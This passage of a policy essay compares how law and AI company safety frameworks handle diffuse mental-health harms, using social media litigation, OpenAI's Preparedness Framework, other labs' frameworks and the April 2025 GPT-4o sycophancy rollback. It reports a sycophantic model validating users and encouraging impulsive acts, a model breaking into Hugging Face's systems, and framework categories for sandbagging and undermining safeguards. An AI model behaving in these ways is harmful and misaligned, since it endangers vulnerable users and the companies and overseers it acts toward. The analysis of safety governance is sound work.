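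The best evidence that social media causes mental harm comes from Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared students whose college already had Facebook with students whose college did not, and reported in 2022 that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for product A, a shift of that size would raise the rate of depression from 2.0% to about 2.45%. But the study covered adults using an early version of Facebook, and a 13-year-old on Instagram today may be affected more, less or differently. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

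Plaintiffs' lawyers sued without waiting for a scientific consensus. Their first obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online companies from liability for what their users post. The lawyers argued that the defect lay in the design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, regardless of what the posts contained. In March 2025, the federal court handling many of the cases allowed negligent-design claims to proceed. The court asked whether a feature functions like a product, regardless of whether it is tangible, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026). The ruling in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies similarly separated design from content.

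The first jury verdict came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She said that compulsive use had given her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, pointed to records of abuse at home and to her therapist, who had never noted social media as a cause. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide only whether the platforms had been a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether they had created them. They found the companies liable for $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Newsday adds that the jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and was not unanimous.

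Kaley won damages for purely mental illness with several competing causes, although the tort rules described earlier suggest that this was nearly impossible. Internal documents helped her considerably. According to one, Meta could "win big with teens" only by bringing them in younger, and jurors could hold this against the company whatever they thought of the epidemiology. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

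Only one jury in the Los Angeles cases has reached a verdict, which is a weak basis for predicting others. The next two teenagers chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the second trial, and Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection in November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

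State governments had an easier case to prove. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case mainly about child predators. A group of states had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed its apps to encourage compulsive use, lied about the risks and illegally collected young children's data. Four of those states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing.

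Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, MLex (2026) reports, and about $5 billion more if its main competitors accept similar terms. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, well under 1% of Meta's annual revenue. The changes to the apps may therefore matter more to the company than the money. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) and California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describe the main ones for users under 18:

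- a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift, with enforced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no notifications at night or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- checks on users' ages, and an independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff

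If TikTok, YouTube and Snap agree to comparable rules, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Without such a clause, teenagers could move to another app, and Meta would lose users with little improvement in anyone's health.

The Meta settlement leaves some of the alleged defects in place. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who points out that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, the group behind several of the chatbot suits, objects that the settlement relies too much on parents. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the opposite concern, that the states obtained restrictions that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them. AI companies could raise the same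 objection, since a chatbot's output is even closer to speech than a feed's design is.

Neither the verdict nor the settlement resolved the scientific dispute, and nobody knows how much harm two decades of delay caused. The settlement might produce better evidence. The auditor will assess whether the measures work, and CyberInsider reports that a new research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it. But people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, and if Meta introduces the limits for all teenagers at once, researchers will again have no comparison group.

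### The conditions that preceded action

Three conditions were in place before officials acted on leaded petrol, medicines and social media. Evidence from a comparison group was central only to the decisions on medicines and the later cuts in lead.

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Medicines | Social media | Chatbots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the maker could not withhold | Government blood tests | Trial results and side-effect reports | Leaked and court-ordered documents | Little so far |
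| Power to act without identifying victims | Clean Air Act | Drug approval and labelling | State consumer-protection law | Yes, in some places |
| A workable alternative | Unleaded petrol | Other treatments, or a warning label | Limits on teenagers' use | Yes |
| Comparison with unexposed people | Yes, before the 1985 cut | Yes | Limited and disputed | Short trials only |

Chatbots clearly meet the condition of having a workable alternative, because developers can make a model less sycophantic or limit long sessions without withdrawing it, much as refiners could sell petrol without lead. They partly meet the condition on legal powers, since the states suing OpenAI are using the same kind of law they used against Meta. Officials have also moved faster than they did on social media. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the states sued Meta 19 years after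 Facebook opened. The Illinois Attorney General says a coalition of attorneys general had already called on AI companies in 2025 to deal with sycophantic and delusional replies.

For chatbots, the biggest gap is in evidence that companies can't withhold. OpenAI chose to publish its weekly estimates of users in crisis and could stop at any time. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots, and lawsuits may force companies to release internal documents. But no public body measures chatbot users' mental health the way the American government measured lead in blood. The companies have chat logs but no matching record of which users became ill.

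Most of these cases also involved children. The EPA based its 1985 rule on harm to children, even though its economists thought the benefits to men were about ten times as large. The antidepressant warning first covered children and teenagers, and the Meta settlement protects only minors. Regulators also acted to protect adults from rimonabant and varenicline, but in both cases they had trial data or reports from a drug company. They would have a weaker case for acting on a feature like product A than they had for any of these products, because its victims are mostly adults and its maker has no duty to collect such data.

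Facebook accidentally created a comparison group by opening to colleges in stages, and researchers published the result 16 years after the last colleges joined. A chatbot company that introduced a companion feature in stages could learn how it affects users' mental health within a year or two.

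## Which risks can block a release under company safety frameworks

To learn how a companion feature affects depression before releasing it to everyone, a company would need to withhold it from some users while it studied the effect. Few laws require this, so whether it happens depends largely on the company's own rules. The most formal of these are safety frameworks, in which AI developers publish the risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. California and the EU now require the largest developers to have one. OpenAI's is the most useful to examine because it gives explicit criteria for including a risk.

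### From choosing a risk to releasing a model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include set times for testing, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and conditions for halting development.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, staff write a threat model describing how the capability could lead to severe harm, and set two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous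 new threat.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers, with preset scores that suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it.

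The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI may not release a model that has reached High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that has reached Critical also needs safeguards during development. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, but it promises to announce this and to remain more protective than the rival.

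Following these rules can delay training and raise computing costs. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, shortly after another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a two-week pause in some training. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

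A companion feature would go through none of this, because the framework covers a new feature only if it could plausibly take a model over one of the thresholds in a way that existing safeguards don't address. A warmer personality has no bearing on biology or hacking.

### Product A and the five criteria

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it involves "death or grave injury" for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many risks below the bar. This is a reasonable way to run a specialist team, since people who have to check every model for every kind of harm will have less time for pandemics. The bar also excludes plenty of physical harm, including the fault in Product B, which kills 50 users but falls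 far below the bar.

A risk must also meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it: it has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to the severe harm. Product A, the companion feature that causes 10,000 depressive episodes, probably meets this criterion. The pathway is that users spend their evenings with the companion and see less of their friends, and some of them become depressed. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no change in average emotional health, but the criterion doesn't require proof that the harm occurs.

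Product A does worse on measurability, which requires "capability evaluations" that closely track the potential for severe harm. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to make it do so. Almost any modern chatbot can be warm and agreeable on request, so testing for that ability would reveal nothing. Product A's risk depends on how the companion behaves by default, with whom and for how long. The Microsoft detectors measure default behaviour, but nobody has shown that their counts predict depression. A trial with 315,000 people in each group would measure depression directly, but by then 315,000 people would already be using the feature. Product A therefore fails the measurability criterion on the present wording and evidence.

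OpenAI could still add emotional dependence to its framework if it thought the harm might be severe enough. The framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that could be severe but that OpenAI can't yet model or measure well enough. OpenAI defines two of these, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, in terms of a model's "ability and propensity". The framework can therefore already include tendencies as well as abilities, and risks without a mature test.

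Severity depends on whether depression counts as a "grave injury", a term the definition doesn't explain. Depression that puts someone in hospital is grave by any ordinary standard, but an episode that causes no missed work may not be. If one in five of product A's extra episodes were grave, that would be 2,000 people, just enough to count as thousands. If none were, the harm would have to qualify as economic damage. At $20,000 an episode, product A costs its users $200 million, a thousandth of $200 billion. All 10 million users would have to become depressed for the cost to reach $200 billion.

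The wording matters even more for a larger product. If ChatGPT, with 900 million weekly users, raised depression by the same 0.1 percentage points, it would cause 900,000 extra episodes. Counting 200 episodes as equal to one death, as before, this burden is as large as 4,500 deaths. OpenAI's definition would clearly cover 4,500 deaths, but it covers 900,000 depressive episodes only if enough of them count as grave injuries. The episodes would cost $18 billion, which is still far below the definition's threshold for economic damage.

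A harm is net new if nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Whether a harm qualifies depends on how one describes it. Thousands of extra cases of depression from a consumer product are not new, as the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges suggests. But before 2021 no company could have given 10 million people a companion that talks fluently about anything at any hour, for almost nothing. Described that way, the harm from product A might count as net new. The term "threat actor" fits this case badly, though, because nobody is using the companion to attack anyone.

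The fifth criterion requires that the severe harm be felt immediately, or that it be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. Product A's harm is slow, so it fails the first condition. It probably fails the second too, since most people recover from a depressive episode and the company can switch the feature off. The criterion is about whether a remedy exists, so it would be a stretch to count a harm as irremediable because it is hard to detect. Detection is still a fair practical concern, since nobody can apply a remedy until someone notices the problem, and nobody will notice a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% without a very large study.

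A slow harm can still meet this criterion. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades, but children don't regain the IQ points they lose. The estimated loss of 824 million points would be worth about $8 trillion at $10,000 a point, far above OpenAI's economic threshold. A permanent loss on that scale caused by AI could meet both the third and the fifth criteria. There would therefore be a stronger case for including a lasting epistemic harm, such as weaker reasoning in people who had relied on chatbots throughout childhood, than for including depression.

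### The same test for a biological weapon

A biological weapons attack easily meets all five criteria. There is a clear pathway to harm, because a novice could follow a model's instructions to make and release a known pathogen. OpenAI can test whether the model helps at each of five stages, from idea to release. It estimates that the worst agents could kill millions. Novices could not have made and released such a pathogen with 2021 tools. Once a contagious disease is spreading, there may be little anyone can do to stop it.

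OpenAI accepts indirect evidence here. Its tests measure whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure or fix a failed one, which is several steps away from measuring how likely an attack is. OpenAI acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". According to its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is a strong form of precaution because uncertainty counts against release.

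Uncertainty about product A has the opposite effect, because OpenAI doesn't track the risk without a good test. Part of this difference is justified. Scientists know that certain pathogens kill people, so a model's ability to help make one is informative even if nobody has used the model that way. Testing a model's replies is much less informative about depression, because scientists don't know which patterns of replies cause it.

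The stricter presumption would also be unworkable for depression. A trial with 300 people in each group can't rule out that a feature doubles the rate. If a company had to withhold every feature that might double it, it could release almost nothing and would hold back even features that keep people well. A company could instead choose a standard between tracking depression as strictly as a pandemic and leaving it out of the framework. For example, it could require evidence that rules out a large increase before release and a small one later.

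### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked a psychological risk, persuasion, alongside weapons and hacking. A model was Critical if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and did not make it a Research Category.

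OpenAI says that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle them through the Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The framework also mentions continuing research on models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. That research can inform a release decision, but unlike a tracked risk, it has no threshold that would block a release.

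*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes written objections from several critics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to some people, such as children or those who understand little about AI. Her objection is close to the argument about diffuse harm, since an average effect can look mild while a minority suffers badly. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems come close to posing it.

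A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn add that persuasion can benefit people, citing research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only how far a model shifted people's beliefs would penalise those chatbots as much as ones that spread the theories.

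OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed with the removal of persuasion and concluded that only the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm could explain it. He had harshly criticised Meta for introducing the same requirement in its own framework. Yet he gave the best defence of it, conceding that if people can deal with a harm after it starts and "muddle through", that is a good reason to leave the harm out of the framework.

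His objection is that persuasion could prevent a remedy, because people whom a model had persuaded would not want to stop it and might persuade others not to. He was thinking of models far more persuasive than today's, which could convince people of almost anything, including that the models were harmless. A weaker form of the problem already exists with AI companions. Users attached to a companion are likely to oppose changes to it, and those satisfied with a flattering chatbot have no complaint to make. The company can still change the product over users' objections, but if it waits for them to report the harm, it could wait a long time.

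### Manipulation by a bad actor and dependence in ordinary use

Even if the framework covered persuasion again, it would not necessarily cover product A, because manipulation and dependence are different problems. A propagandist who uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake posts wants to change other people's beliefs, and the people harmed are often not users of the chatbot. The propagandist is also breaking the company's rules, so the company can look for the accounts involved and ban them.

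With product A, the person harmed is the customer. A lonely man who talks to his AI companion every night is using it as the company intended, so an investigation would find no misuse. Rules against political campaigning don't apply to him either. Banning his account might end his dependence, but it would punish him for the effects of the product's design and could hurt him more than the companion did.

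OpenAI's framework considers two main ways a severe harm can happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or a misaligned model causes the harm on its own. The man isn't malicious, and the companion isn't misaligned in the framework's sense, which involves deceiving or evading the people in charge of it. It does what the company trained it to do. Mowshowitz noticed a version of this gap when he pointed out that Google's approach to safety also includes harm from mistakes and from interactions between several AI systems, while OpenAI's includes neither. Product A is closest to a mistake, since a company trained a model to please its users without knowing what this would do to them.

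Some cases fall between the two problems. A companion that begs a user to stay, or claims it will suffer if the user leaves, is manipulating that user even though no outsider directs it. If the company had trained it to do this because longer conversations bring in more money, the company would resemble a bad actor. A framework could cover such a companion more easily than product A, because a tester could recognise the behaviour in a transcript.

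### The 2026 governance framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI's published policies began covering manipulation again in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

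The governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its threshold is much lower than the older framework's and close to SB 53's, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The definition probably doesn't cover an AI companion that makes people lonelier, because the companion has no strategy and isn't part of a campaign.

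OpenAI treats even this narrow risk differently from the other three. For each of those, it defines three tiers by what a model can do, although some of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. The section on manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI specifies no level of manipulative ability that would require it to hold a model back. OpenAI says that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing models beforehand.

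This preference for monitoring is defensible for influence operations. A model that writes a good campaign speech can also write good propaganda, and the difference may become visible only when hundreds of accounts post the same message. Monitoring works much less well for dependence. Systems designed to find coordinated abuse detect unusual activity, but product A's users behave like ordinary customers even though more of them become depressed than otherwise would. Monitoring after release could help them only if companies measured their mood and compared it with the mood of people without the feature.

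OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would also change its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the document, written mostly in 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI said it wanted to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release. The announcement did not address users' mental health.

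OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It applied the existing thresholds when it released Astra in September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its 18 November account of its safeguards, is organised around containing models during research, testing their alignment before internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Misuse and misalignment are also the two sources of harm in the 2025 framework.

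It is also unclear who will apply the rewritten rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 versions of the other large developers' frameworks were broadly similar, all concentrating on weapons, hacking or the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's was the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. All three companies revise their frameworks, so later versions may differ.

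| Framework | Main risks with thresholds | Manipulation | Dependence in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Removed | Not covered |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Covered, but without tiers | Not covered |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Weapons, automated AI research | No threshold | Not covered |
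| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Has its own threshold | Not covered |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No threshold | Not covered |

A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially, in high-stakes situations and over the course of interactions with it. The result must be additional harm on a severe scale. A leading developer therefore considers manipulation specific enough to test for, which weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring. The phrase "over the course of interactions" also suits chatbots, because it allows for effects that build up during a conversation.

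Product A would still fall outside DeepMind's manipulation threshold, because DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse and no one is misusing the companion. The threshold also concerns changes in what people believe and do, whereas depression is an illness that may leave a person's beliefs largely unchanged. A chatbot that gradually convinced thousands of users that strangers were watching them would come closer to meeting the threshold, but only if someone had deliberately used it that way.

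When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. This reasoning is open to the same objection as OpenAI's measurability criterion. If a company doesn't have to commit to addressing a risk until the risk is well understood, it has little reason to fund the research needed to understand it.

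Meta's framework matters mainly because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it partly informed OpenAI's own criteria. It covered catastrophic outcomes that were plausible, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Like product A, the compulsive use of Meta's own apps, over which the states sued the company, would have failed these criteria because it develops slowly and users can in principle stop.

Like the state laws on frontier AI, all these frameworks also leave out much bodily harm. They mostly cover risks that could lead to a sudden catastrophe, usually caused by an attacker or an uncontrolled model. This is evidence that companies don't simply give physical harm priority over psychological harm. It is weaker evidence that they treat the two equally, because a physical harm can qualify if it is large and sudden enough, while depression and dependence are almost never sudden.

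### Safety tests outside the frameworks

OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms elsewhere, and for dependence this is at least partly true. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its models. The *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* confirms that these tests are part of the pre-release safety review. The mental health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers replies related to unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

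OpenAI therefore does look for psychological harm before it releases a model, though this is not apparent from its Preparedness Framework alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, including adults. It adds stricter limits for users under 18, including a ban on romantic roleplay, and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for this group.

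Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High for biology can't be released until the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed its safeguards. The system card reports how models score on difficult conversations about self-harm or attachment, but its account of these tests gives no minimum score for release. OpenAI may well have an internal standard, but outsiders can't tell what it is or whether a poor result has ever delayed a model.

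The tests also measure the model's outputs rather than their effects on users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that another language model grades each output, and that the main score is the share of outputs that don't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI draws many of the test conversations from hard cases in real use, and it warns that the results don't show how often such failures happen in typical use.

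## How companies have decided actual releases

In early May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had released a ChatGPT update even though some of its testers had doubts about the chatbot's personality. Three weeks later, Anthropic explained why a concern about weapons had led it to release a new model, Claude Opus 4, with safeguards that the model might not need. Neither company's tests could settle its staff's concern, but only Anthropic acted on the concern before release, a contrast that later decisions complicate.

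### Weapons safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them for any model that the company hasn't yet shown to be well below that threshold. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. In its full report on the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic said that the new model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, but nobody knew whether a real novice would get further with its help.

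Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule the risk out. Separate programs checked users' messages and the model's replies in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. The company paid outsiders to find ways around these filters. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model harder to steal. The filters added moderate computing costs and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

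OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The model refused suspicious requests, and a monitoring system flagged others for experts to review. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, noted that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a High rating, so outsiders could not check its whole response to the risk.

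The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025, again without definitive evidence. In May 2026 it extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind most everyday chats.

The companies released all of these models to the public, with added safeguards that most customers would never notice. This precaution was much less burdensome for the companies than cancelling a release.

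### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI gave up more for caution in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause described earlier. A longer hold applied to its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after imposing new security requirements, but still held back some smaller experiments.

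OpenAI's new monitoring rules put the burden of proof on continuing work after an alarm. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The company said the wider security overhaul had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the earlier break-in at Hugging Face alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

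Not every developer thought a pause was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

The risk at issue was hacking, which mostly causes people to lose money, data or control of their computers, rather than physical or psychological harm. An attack on a hospital could still injure patients. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will delay valuable work over a risk it has not confirmed, but not that it takes physical harm more seriously than psychological harm. OpenAI had also just watched one of its models break into another company's systems, which is more persuasive than any estimate of future harm.

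### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of a decision about a chatbot's personality. It covers an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly by rewarding replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users tend to favor replies that agree with them, and the company later concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

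Before release, the update went through four kinds of check. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

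None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had become part of the release process. When the testers' impressions conflicted with good test scores, OpenAI relied on the scores.

Journalists have described stronger objections than the vague unease mentioned in OpenAI's own account. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but others overruled the team because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. In both accounts, user approval outweighed the internal concerns.

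OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health. It did not estimate how many people the update had harmed, which would have been very hard to do after only a few days of use.

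The reversal was fast, but it only returned users to an earlier GPT-4o. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints the Times investigation, reports that Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails in March. People wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Those conversations came before the April update, so the update can't have caused them, and withdrawing it could not have removed the cause.

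OpenAI's good results came from tests that did not look for sycophancy, so they provided almost no evidence about it. The only evidence on that point was the testers' unease, which was correct. This weakens the argument that the different treatment of Opus 4 was justified because Anthropic had test results suggesting danger, while OpenAI had only impressions.

### The promise to block launches

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, relying on indirect measurements or staff judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

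When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported progress in reducing the model's sycophancy but had no standard test yet for emotional reliance or for conversations with users who might be psychotic or manic. It wrote those tests in October and ran them on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. Only 51% of replies complied with its policy on emotional reliance and 27% with its policy on mental health. An updated model scored 98% and 93%, which shows how much OpenAI could improve within weeks once it could measure these problems. The tests use hard cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT failed troubled users in general.

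Later releases have not always kept those gains. The table lists the main declines in OpenAI's published scores for three everyday chat models. Each score is the share of replies that complied with the company's policies. The tests changed over time, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Release | Test | Previous model | New model | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% | Slight regression |
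| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% | Slight regression |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance | 99.5% | 96.3% | Not statistically significant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | Largely comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | Statistically significant regression |

OpenAI released all three. It called the declines slight in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), but the rate of bad replies had roughly quadrupled for emotional reliance and doubled for mental health. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance but not on mental health, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. It said it was investigating and would improve the models.

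OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results from a harder test, in which another model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. Bad replies on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI could not distinguish the rise from chance. A test in which a sevenfold increase in failures could be due to chance is too small to determine whether a model should be released, however realistic its conversations are.

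The August release is the clearest case because the decline in safety was statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that the rate of bad replies about self-harm had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to investigate why the results differed.

Real use is in principle the better guide, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But undesirable replies are so rare that a trial can easily miss an increase. Suppose they occur in one conversation in 100,000, and each version of the model handles 500,000 conversations. The old version would give five bad replies on average and a version twice as bad would give ten, but chance could plausibly produce that difference. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that such measurements had wide error bars. Nine months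 later, it relied on one when it released a model that had done worse on the more sensitive test with simulated users.

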